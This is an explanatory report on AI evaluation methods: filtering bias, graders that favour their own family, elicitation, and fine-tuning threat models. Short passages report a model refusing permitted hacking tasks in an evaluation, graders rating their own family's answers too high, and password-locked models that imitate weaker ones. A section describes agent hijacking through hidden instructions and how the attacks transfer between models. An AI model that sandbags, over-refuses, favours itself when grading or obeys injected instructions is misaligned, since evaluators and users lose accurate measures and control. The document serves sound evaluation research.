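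In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in real data. They filtered four language-understanding datasets against each of 18 models, all small by today's standards, and then tested every model on what was left. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would score about 33 percent. The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. A model tested on a dataset filtered by a copy of itself typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

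The best-known benchmark built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors had to try each question on several frontier models before submitting it. The system rejected an exact-answer question if the models could solve it, and a multiple-choice question unless the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly by design, and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

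Scores on the exam are therefore hard to compare across time. In the later journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium list GPT-4o at 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6 and GPT-5 at 25.3. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, but part of the gap comes from the way the exam was built, because contributors wrote the questions to defeat models of GPT-4o's generation and GPT-5 came too late for the filter. Developers of the later models could also have seen the public questions, which is why the consortium lists those models separately.

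Filtering also concentrates mistakes. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will seem to have failed, so the question stays in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong keys and the filtering model can solve 80 percent of the other 950. The builders keep 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. Phang and colleagues saw something like this when stronger filters left more of the examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Humanity's Last Exam seems to have had the same problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the exam and measures how the original's flaws bias reported accuracy. It cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

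Builders still filter against models, though many now do it more gently:

- *SABRE* (2026), a method for building tests of models that read images, keeps only what one filtering model gets wrong. It requires a person to verify every item, because a wrong answer may be the fault of the item.
- *ARCH-B* (2026) tried 2,200 candidate questions on four models from four companies and kept the 1,013 that at most two of them answered correctly, for people to review. From its counts, the four models would average about 36 percent on that pool, a figure that reflects the filter as well as their skill.
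- *APEX-Accounting* (2026) selected whole groups of related tasks by the average score of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That leaves in some tasks that the three can do, and no single model's failures decide the content.

The bias can also favour the filtering model. For *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the researchers kept only physics problems that GPT-5 could solve, as a check that the answers were right. They warn that these problems probably favour GPT-5's family in a comparison, and intend them for training, not benchmarking.

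It is less clear whether filtering against one model also disadvantages its relatives. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions refused by at least two of five models, each from a different family. If the filter had biased the scores, those families should look safer than others, and the filtering models should look safer than their siblings. The 15 models from those families did score higher on average than three models from other families, but the researchers attribute this to the strong Claude and GPT models in the group, not to the filter. With only three models from other families, their result can't rule out a moderate bias. Still, comparing a filtering model with its siblings is a sensible check that other benchmark builders could copy with little effort.

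An alternative is to look at the results of many past systems and keep the tasks that about half of them solved. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that these tasks give the most information about how agents rank, while tasks that nearly all or nearly no agents can do add little. It also warns of distortion when a new agent uses a scaffold unlike those in the historical results, so this method is neutral only to the extent that the new system resembles the old ones.

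Access to the target can therefore make a test less neutral, because a builder who uses the target to throw out easy questions biases the test against that model. A builder without access can't make that mistake, and can reduce the milder version of this bias by filtering against proxy models from several companies or by setting difficulty from human results. An older model from the target's own company is fine for finding unclear questions but risky for deciding which questions to keep. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to filter it. Evaluators who list that model's score next to others should mark it as not comparable.

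### Graders that favour their own family

When an AI model marks the answers, the scoring can be biased even if the tasks are fair. The main worry is that graders give higher scores to their own answers or those of related models.

A grader's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers need an independent measure of quality, usually human ratings. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI graders' scores with human ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of other models in the same family, higher than the human ratings would explain. The logic is the same as in a DIF test, with human ratings in place of estimated ability. Those graders are now at least two generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

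A modest bias in the grader can produce a visible gap between equally accurate models. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader comes from the same family as the first. It accepts every correct answer, but it also wrongly accepts 20 percent of the first model's incorrect answers and 5 percent of the second's. The first model then scores 68 and the second 62. The grader is still right about 92 percent of the first model's answers and 98 percent of the second's, so a single figure for its agreement with human experts would be high despite the bias.

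Builders can find this bias only if they measure agreement separately for answers from each model family and have enough answers. In the UK AI Security Institute's usual recheck of 50 answers, 20 would be incorrect at the same 60 percent success rate, and the grader in the example would wrongly accept about four from its own family and one from another. A difference of four to one in samples that small could easily be luck. The recheck is good for catching a grader that fails on a new style of answer, but detecting a preference of this size would require several times as many incorrect answers.

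How much a grader can favour particular models depends on the questions. Humanity's Last Exam uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade all models, including OpenAI's own, but the answers are short and the grader mostly decides whether two expressions are equivalent. HarmBench requires more judgement. In the data that Stewart and colleagues analysed, the graders were GPT-4o and a Llama model, so one of the two companies being compared had a related model among the graders and the other didn't. The researchers list the graders' possible biases as a limitation, and some of the 13 prompts could have been flagged more because of the grading than because of how the models behaved.

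The safest way to keep scoring model-neutral is to use a rule that doesn't involve a model, such as checking whether the password in a cyber range was recovered. For open-ended answers, evaluators can use grader models from several companies and check whether the ranking stays the same when they leave out each one in turn.

### Scoring the same way, prompting differently

The International Network's best-practice document, published in July 2026, distinguishes comparability in how outputs are judged from comparability in how they are produced. Evaluators should always judge outputs with the same criteria, marking guide and graders. How strictly they standardise the production of outputs, including whether every model gets exactly the same prompt, depends on what they want to learn.

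If a hospital wants to know which model works best with the instructions already in its software, evaluators should use the same prompt and settings for every model. A low score is fair for a model that responds badly to that prompt, because the model would do badly in the hospital too. If a government wants to know whether any of five models could help someone make a weapon, using the same prompt for all of them may underestimate what one of them can do. Evaluators should then look for the prompt that suits each model, using questions that aren't in the final test. The same set of test questions can serve both purposes, but the two sets of scores measure different things and shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

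The rule is sensible, but using the same grader for every model doesn't make the scoring neutral, because a grader that favours models from its own family will do so consistently. The document partly covers this by also telling evaluators to check the grader for bias and compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample. That sample has to include answers from each model family in the comparison to serve as a check on neutrality.

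A marking guide can also favor one model. The document allows evaluators to refine a guide after they see early outputs, as long as they record each change. If those outputs all come from one model, the revised guide may reward that model's phrasing and fail to credit equally good answers in another style. To keep scores comparable, evaluators would have to re-mark earlier models' answers with the revised guide, which is one reason to save full transcripts.

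Even with identical prompts, the same open model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it. For example, one host may limit how much text the model can read or compress its weights to save money. The document recommends that evaluators record the host and compare a few results with published scores before the main run.

### Petri and Bloom: one procedure, different conversations

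Some evaluations have no fixed list of questions to check. Anthropic has released two open-source tools in which AI models conduct the test. The tools mostly measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its user, rather than what it can do.

With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target model tries to use, and adapts each message to what the target has just done. It can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A "judge" model reads the finished transcript and rates it on a list of concerns, including deception and flattery. In Petri's first published use, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such descriptions.

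Bloom, released two months later, tests for one behaviour at a time. The researcher describes the behaviour. The tool then works out what would count as an example, writes scenarios, plays them out with the target and has a judge score the conversations. Its main result is the share of conversations in which the behaviour clearly appears.

Both tools are modular. Researchers can build the whole test without the target and run it with black-box access. It is harder to tell whether the scores are comparable, because no two models have the same conversation. Adaptive exams for people also give each candidate different questions, but the examiners have already measured the difficulty of every question, so they can put all the candidates on one scale. The auditor makes up messages on the spot, so nobody has measured their difficulty.

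A Petri or Bloom evaluation resembles an oral examination in which one examiner tests every candidate, working from the same notes and following up on each candidate's answers. The examination is fair to the extent that the examiner is equally good at testing all of them. A score can then be read as how often a particular auditor, with given instructions and a given number of turns, drew out behaviour that a particular judge counted. Read this way, it means the same thing for every model. Claiming that one model is more honest than another also requires the auditor to be equally effective against both. It might not be if it is closely related to one target and finds that target's weak points more easily, or if one target more readily detects that it is being tested.

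The judge needs a separate check. Anthropic compared scores from Bloom's possible judges with human scores for 40 transcripts, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That is strong evidence that the judge can tell when a behaviour is clearly present or clearly absent. It doesn't show whether the judge is as strict with Claude models as with others, and 40 transcripts divided among several model families would be too few to find out.

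The International Network's document does not cover tests of behaviour or of agents, including these tools, but its principle can still be applied. A developer who wants to find the worst behaviour in one model should let the auditor adapt freely, because the results do not need to be comparable. Someone who wants to rank models should fix the auditor, judge, instructions, scenarios and length of conversation, and repeat the test enough times to measure the variation between runs. They should then repeat the ranking with an auditor and a judge from different companies. If the order of the models stays the same, the test is neutral enough for that comparison. If each company's model ranks first when the judge is from the same company, the scores reflect the choice of judge more than the models' behaviour.

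## How much of the work of finding a model's best performance must be redone for each model?

A test with fair questions and fair scoring can still underestimate a model if evaluators use a prompt or scaffold that suits other models better. Much of the preparation usually carries over to the next model, but evaluators can't tell how much until they try it. A poor fit can lower a strong model's score by more than its lead over its rivals. Builders who never get access to the target model have to leave the final adjustments to whoever runs the test, or accept a score that may be too low.

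Evaluators can elicit more of a model's ability without changing its weights by using better prompts, worked examples, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and larger reasoning budgets. Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, requires deeper access. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks". It also refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

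UK AISI found that models behaved differently in the same set-up. It gave nine models the same scaffold and tools for 71 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and analysed the 6,390 transcripts. One model refused in at least 30 percent of its attempts, usually by typing the refusal into the tool for submitting answers. Three others called a tool in fewer than three-quarters of their messages, although the scaffold depended on tool calls. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning budget. The success rates alone would not have shown any of this, and the institute concluded that it couldn't say whether the model that refused could have solved those tasks.

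### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines that set out the steps of elicitation in order. They rely on two separate sets of tasks, a dev set for tuning and a test set for evaluation.

1. Evaluators give the model the best scaffold and tools they have, including a command line and a way of managing long tasks. (METR also asks for some basic fine-tuning.)
2. They run the model on the tuning set, read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause.
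3. They fix what they can and repeat the process. They may stop once they have fixed every easily fixable problem and dealt with all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, it is enough to have dealt with the five most important.
4. They run the model on the evaluation set, which they haven't used for tuning, and record the score.
5. They look for warning signs and write down why the model failed each task that it failed.

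Most of what follows depends on the sorting in step 2. A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any other set of tasks. For example, the software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse, or submit an answer without checking it when it has plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR's third category, "tradeoffs", covers failures whose correction would help on some tasks and hurt on others, as when a model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

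Evaluators may correct spurious failures, even on the evaluation set, by rerunning the task, repairing the faulty step or counting the run as a success, but they must leave real failures as they are. The reasoning is that anyone with a little more time would remove the spurious failures, so the score should reflect what the model could do without them. METR acknowledges that this can overestimate a model's performance if evaluators classify real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if they classify spurious failures as real.

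METR called the guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It had some evidence that the spurious category was worth separating. In a small test on GPT-4o, METR took ten failed runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion and had it choose again at that point. Four of the ten then succeeded. Some might have succeeded on an ordinary second try, so this patch probably accounts for fewer than four of the successes.

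Builders can prepare for most of this without the target model by writing the scaffold, dividing the tasks into sets, and trying the whole procedure on a reference model, which METR recommends anyway. Steps 2 and 3 have to wait for the target, because the failures that need fixing are its own. The evaluators need complete transcripts and enough time to read them, but they don't need to see inside the model. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the elicitation within a month.

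METR's current practice for measuring time horizons follows the same outline. For each new model, METR chooses a scaffold on a small tuning set, fixes spurious failures, and then runs every task in a larger evaluation set six times. These roughly 1,000 runs would in theory take about a day. With setup, restarts and checks for cheating, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

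### When time ran out: o1-preview in 2024

METR's test of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, is the best-known case of an evaluation that ended before the evaluator had finished eliciting the model's best performance. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, METR could test the models until 9 September 2024. It had received an early version of o1-preview 14 days before that date, the smaller o1-mini 12 days before and o1-preview itself six days before.

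With METR's simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already publicly available. METR then adapted the scaffold, in part by letting the model choose among several possible actions at each step, and o1-preview matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. When METR's access ended, many of the remaining failures looked fixable and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits, so METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

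A group that had built its scaffold on older models and run it unchanged would have underestimated o1-preview. METR was still finding improvements when it stopped, so it's unclear how many days would have been enough. Reasoning models were also new in 2024, and evaluators probably have to adapt more for a new kind of model than for the next model of a familiar kind.

### Why tuning questions can't also be scoring questions

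When evaluators try many prompts and keep the best, they select partly for luck. Take the imaginary chemistry test of 200 questions, with 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If evaluators try 20 prompts on the 146 tuning questions, and the model's true success rate is 60 percent with every one of them, chance alone will make the best prompt appear to score about 68 percent. Its expected score on the 50 unused questions is still 60. (The calculation treats every answer as a fresh 60 percent chance. In practice a model gets some questions right with any prompt and others wrong with any prompt, which makes the inflation smaller.)

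The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this three-way split in its July 2026 guidance and calls tuning on the questions used for the reported score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. No question should be in more than one set, and evaluators shouldn't look at the evaluation set while tuning. The proportions matter less than having enough questions to tune on. A builder with 5,000 questions could use a few hundred for tuning and keep the rest for the score.

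METR's guidelines are looser on this point, since evaluators read the failures on the evaluation set and repair the spurious ones. This is defensible for a single model if the repairs would work on any tasks. It becomes riskier when the same team tests the next model, because the team knows where models tend to fail on the evaluation set and may tune with that in mind. The tuning set can be reused for each model, but builders who expect many rounds of testing should reserve some new evaluation tasks for later rounds.

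METR's guidelines include a check for overfitting. If the model does much better on the tuning set than on the evaluation set, and especially if it fails in different ways on the two, the adjustments may work only on the tuning tasks.

### Moving prompts and examples from one model to another

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight mostly inexpensive models on chess puzzles to find out how well prompts tuned for one model work on others. Every model started with the same one-sentence instruction. Six automatic methods for improving the prompt then rewrote the instruction, added worked examples or did both. The study used 559 puzzles for tuning and another 559 for scoring. It cost about $800 in total and needed only black-box access to the models.

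Adding examples by one simple method raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3 to 32.4 percent and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.7 to 23.2 percent. None of the six methods improved Luna's average. Flash Lite started behind Luna and Muse Spark but scored higher than both when each model had its best prompt.

The researchers then took the best prompt from each of seven models and tested it on the seven other models. The prompt helped in 31 of the 49 pairs, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. Flash Lite's prompt had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it made five of the other seven worse. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev, one of the weakest models, and improved all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

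A proxy's best prompt is therefore more likely to help than to harm, but the size of the gain on the proxy is a poor guide to the gain on the target. Lesort and colleagues chose which prompts to transfer by their best runs on the scoring puzzles, which somewhat overstates how well each prompt performs on its own model. That doesn't affect the finding that a third of the transfers did harm.

Two other studies had less favourable results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts between models on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4 percent on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1, but generally less, and in a few cases they did worse than the untuned prompt. The effects in all three studies are mostly a few points, which matters for a close ranking but would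 seldom change a judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

Worked examples can fail more completely when moved to another model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in a prompt to the minimum that one model needed, then tested the shortened examples on five other models. Examples shortened for a small Gemma model met 96.7 percent of the requirements on the other five, but those shortened for a Qwen model produced no output on any of them. Versions that kept more information transferred better. A builder who has only a proxy should therefore write examples in full, even if shorter ones work on the proxy.

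### Moving scaffolds

Scaffolds can matter much more than prompts. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four general-purpose scaffolds, which they call harnesses. The table shows the percentage of 63 difficult command-line tasks that each combination solved.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
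| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41 | 43 | 32 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Claude ranks first in OpenHands but 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra in PI. Its lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could be due to chance, but the gap in PI is too large for that. If evaluators had to use one scaffold for every model, openJiuwen has the highest average score across the five models. Kimi scores as well in openJiuwen as in its best scaffold, while Claude scores 16 points below its best.

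Many of the differences come from small features of the software. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a run hangs if the model starts a command that never finishes. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most commands and did well with PI. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failed action. It ended 55 runs that way across the three benchmarks in the study, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command with a missing part. Under METR's guidelines, most such failures would count as spurious. Evaluators could find them by reading a few dozen transcripts from the target model and fix them with minor changes, but a builder using a different model as a proxy might never see them.

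*SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, compared four models in two scaffolds made by AI companies and also found that neither scaffold was consistently better. These studies compare off-the-shelf scaffolds. A builder would also want to know how a scaffold tuned on one model performs on another. Four papers have tested this with automatic tuning: *MemoHarness* (2026), *Harness^2* (2026), *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *Reinforcement Building* (2026).

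| Study | Tuned on | Moved to | Change from the new model's basic scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | +3.8 to +23.3 points, average +9.8 |
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | +17.3 points |
| | | Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.6 points |
| | | Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.3 points |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 points overall, but −10.5 on one software project |
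| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 points |
| | | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 points |

Most of the transfers helped, which is a good reason to tune a scaffold on a proxy before the target model is available. But a transferred scaffold can beat a basic one without being the best available. *Reinforcement Building* checked this for Gemma-4-31B, which gained 32.2 points from a scaffold tuned on Gemma itself and 24.5 points, about three-quarters as much, from the transferred one. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the transferred scaffold than with no tuning.

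Evaluators don't necessarily need the developer's own scaffold. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which the companies had optimised for their own models, and found no statistically significant difference in either case. METR resampled its results at random many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, in 50.7 percent of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe, which proposes and rates several actions before taking one, in 14.5 percent.

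Li and colleagues found much the same with newer models. Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Code was the best for Claude on two of their three benchmarks.

METR had matched its scaffolds to the models, so its result doesn't show that any reasonable scaffold is good enough. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. METR originally developed Triframe for o1-preview and now regards it as suited to reasoning models in general. For many models, it may therefore be enough to keep a short list of good scaffolds and choose among them by testing on the target model. Evaluators add to the list as they adapt to new kinds of models.

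### Attacks developed for one model

Tests of how well a model resists attack depend more on the particular model being tested than tests of ability do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks against that model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81 percent of the time.

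The team developed the attacks on one random group of tasks and measured them on another, so tuning on the scored tasks can't explain the rise. The attacks also worked in three simulated settings that the team hadn't used to develop them. CAISI reports no test of the new attacks on other models, so it is harder to judge how much of the increase came from fitting the attacks to this model and how much came from skilled people inventing better attacks.

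In a later competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded against every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked across many models. Attacks that had succeeded against more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true.

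This is a problem for builders, whose proxies are usually older or openly released models. If the target resists attacks better than the proxy, as developers intend, testing it with attacks that worked on the proxy will make it look safer than it is. This is another reason to give people who build attack tests live access to the target and permission to send it many attacks.

### Repeated attempts and reasoning budgets

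A model that fails once may succeed on a later try. When CAISI repeated attacks on five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. The number of attempts to allow depends more on the threat than on the model, so builders can set it in advance. Someone breaking into a computer can see whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, but a novice with ten different answers to a chemistry question may have no way to tell which is right. The gain from extra attempts depends on how often the target model succeeds at each task, so builders can't infer it from a proxy's gain.

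Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, but choosing the same setting doesn't guarantee the same amount of reasoning. Li and colleagues requested "high" effort everywhere but warn that the label may correspond to different budgets in different scaffolds, and the two models in the UK institute's study barely reasoned despite being on "high". The International Network advises evaluators to report the setting, because more reasoning generally improves results at a higher cost. Evaluators also have to check how much the target actually reasons, and they can't do that by testing a proxy.

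The table brings together what builders can do early for each technique and what evaluators have to do again.

| Technique | Prepare on a proxy | Redo on the target | Access needed for the redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Clear instructions and several alternative wordings | Choose a wording and adjust it | Black-box, with enough queries to run the tuning set many times |
| Worked examples | A pool of correct examples, written out in full | Check whether examples help, and how many to use | The same |
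| Tools | Working tools with clear instructions | Check that the model calls them correctly | Black-box, with a record of every tool call and error |
| Scaffolds | Two or three scaffolds of different designs | Choose one and fix spurious failures | Black-box, with full transcripts and high usage limits; written reasoning helps |
| Repeated attempts | A number of attempts that fits the threat | Make the attempts | Black-box, with high usage limits |
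| Reasoning budgets | A plan for which settings to compare | Find the best setting and check that the model uses it | Control of the setting and a count of the reasoning used |

All of this needs only black-box access, so redoing it mainly takes time. The exception is refusals, which METR treats as spurious failures. If changing the prompt doesn't remove them, evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards.

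### Do newer models need less tuning?

It is reasonable to expect that builders will have to redo less of this work for each model as models become more capable. A more capable model should understand an awkward prompt, recover from a tool error and manage without an elaborate scaffold. If so, a builder could use one simple set-up for every model.

Some evidence supports this. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with more elaborate ones on software repairs. OpenHands beat the minimal scaffold by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The advantage didn't decline smoothly in every model family, possibly because the weakest models can't make use of a complicated scaffold. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by no more than 8 points but changed the number of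 tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

The most direct test, Starace's (2026) *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found the opposite. It preregistered the prediction that frontier models would depend less on their scaffold than mid-tier ones, then ran five models in three scaffolds on general research tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points. This was a larger change than for either of the smaller Claude models, so the prediction failed. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because it falls to 14 points if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures, and because the simplest scaffold had a different web-browsing tool from the other two.

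*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds and found that whether stronger models varied less between scaffolds depended on how success was measured. They did on one measure (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relationship when only full marks counted (+0.16). In Li and colleagues' results, the model that varied most between scaffolds was Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest. Dependence on the scaffold may be falling on average, but the exceptions include some of the best models available, and an evaluator can't know whether the next model they test will be one of them.

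Another argument for a fixed set-up is that spending the same effort on every model is fair, even if it leaves some ability undiscovered. Unequal effort does distort comparisons. Starace notes that METR's original work on time horizons included two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two of its models and lighter elicitation for the rest. If evaluators always tune the newest model hardest, some of its apparent progress over older models will come from the extra tuning.

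Using an identical prompt or scaffold for every model doesn't mean equal effort went into each, because the prompt or scaffold may already contain weeks of tuning for an earlier model. A fairer rule is to give each model the same tuning procedure, budget and choice of scaffolds, and let the final settings differ. Lesort and colleagues did roughly this with prompts when they applied the same six methods to every model, each with its standard settings. Even this rule doesn't bring every model equally close to its best, because some improve faster with tuning than others.

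A stated and equal budget is a good standard for ranking models but a poor one for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, because users who want to misuse it won't stop when the evaluators' budget runs out. For that decision, evaluators should keep tuning while the score is still rising. If they must stop sooner, they should report the score as a lower limit and list the fixable failures that remain, much as METR did with o1-preview.

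## What access is needed when users could retrain the model?

Some users can fine-tune a model on their own data, and an evaluator who can't may miss abilities that those users could bring out. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore argue that people who build misuse tests need access equivalent to what people who might misuse the model have. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw on safety engineering to make a similar argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They argue that evaluators should test a model under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use, just as engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load.

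Matching someone's access also means matching their money and skill. If two people have the same weights, but one can afford an afternoon of training and the other a month, they probably won't end up with equally capable models.

### Four ways a model can be available

| How the model is available | What someone misusing it can do | What an evaluator needs to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Send prompts and try to get round the safeguards | Black-box access to the public version and to one without safeguards |
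| Fine-tuning interface | Also train the model on uploaded data, within the company's rules | The same interface, with the company's checks on the data both on and off |
| Openly released weights | Train or edit the model in any way, unmonitored and for as long as they like | The weights, or equal control over training, and a large computing budget |
| Closed weights that a thief might take | The same as with open weights, once the theft succeeds | The same as for open weights, probably on the developer's premises |

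People who use a chat product can't change its weights, so an evaluator doesn't need to fine-tune it to match what they can do. The version without safeguards stands in for jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Fine-tuning can still help evaluators anticipate such jailbreaks. Che and colleagues tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of a small Llama model that they or others had trained to forget it. On 64 of the 65, fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt-based attacks. On 60, it recovered at least as much as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute. All the versions came from one model, so the relationship may be weaker for other models.

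When users fine-tune a model through a company's interface, the company's checks on uploaded data are one of the safeguards. An evaluator can measure how well the checks work by testing with them on, but has to test with them off to find out what an attacker could achieve by disguising the data. Customers can't turn the checks off, so the company has to arrange that access for the evaluator.

Open weights are the most demanding case because the developer can't take them back. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing before an open release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Developers haven't always done this. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no attacks that changed the models themselves.

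Thurnherr and colleagues extend the rule to theft. Because someone might leak a closed model's weights after release, they advise testing some closed models as if the developer were going to publish the weights, but they don't say which models. The obvious candidates are models that would be very dangerous after fine-tuning and whose developer can't be confident of keeping out a skilled thief. A group able to steal a frontier model's weights can probably also afford a lot of training, so the evaluator's budget may have to be larger than for an open release aimed at hobbyists.

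### What evaluators need in order to fine-tune

Evaluators first need training data. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards its better attempts. For the imaginary chemistry test, chemists could write model answers to a few hundred extra questions, or turn their marking guide into a scoring rule. As with prompt tuning, questions used for training can't also be used to score the model.

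Evaluators also need to control how large each adjustment to the weights is, how many times training goes through the data, and whether it changes all the weights or only a small added set, a method called LoRA that takes less compute. Too little training leaves abilities hidden and too much can damage the model's other skills, so it helps to save copies during training and compare them on a separate set of questions.

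Retraining a small open model to remove its refusals takes little computing, but a serious attempt to make a large model better at a difficult subject can cost millions of dollars.

Builders can prepare much of this on a proxy. They can write the data, program the scoring rule, try out settings and check that training raises the score. Other people can then apply the resulting training recipe to other models. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks and tests in one toolkit for this kind of reuse. It also notes that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, so builders have capable proxies.

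The trained proxy is of little use for testing the target. Training changes a model's weights, and a different model has different weights, often in a different arrangement, so evaluators can't normally copy the changes across. They have to train the target itself, and the training settings that suited the proxy may not suit the target.

A company's fine-tuning interface gives users only part of the control they would have with the weights. Typically they upload examples, choose from the settings the company offers and send prompts to the resulting model. The company sees the data and can reject it. Someone who holds the weights can use any training method and write their own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. They can also examine the model's internals and start again as often as they can afford. An evaluator with only the interface can therefore reproduce what a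 customer could do, but not everything that someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights could do.

### Testing elicitation on models with hidden abilities

To test whether fine-tuning reveals what a model can do, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

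On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries much less information. When many of the examples were wrong, performance stayed below its true level no matter how many the researchers used.

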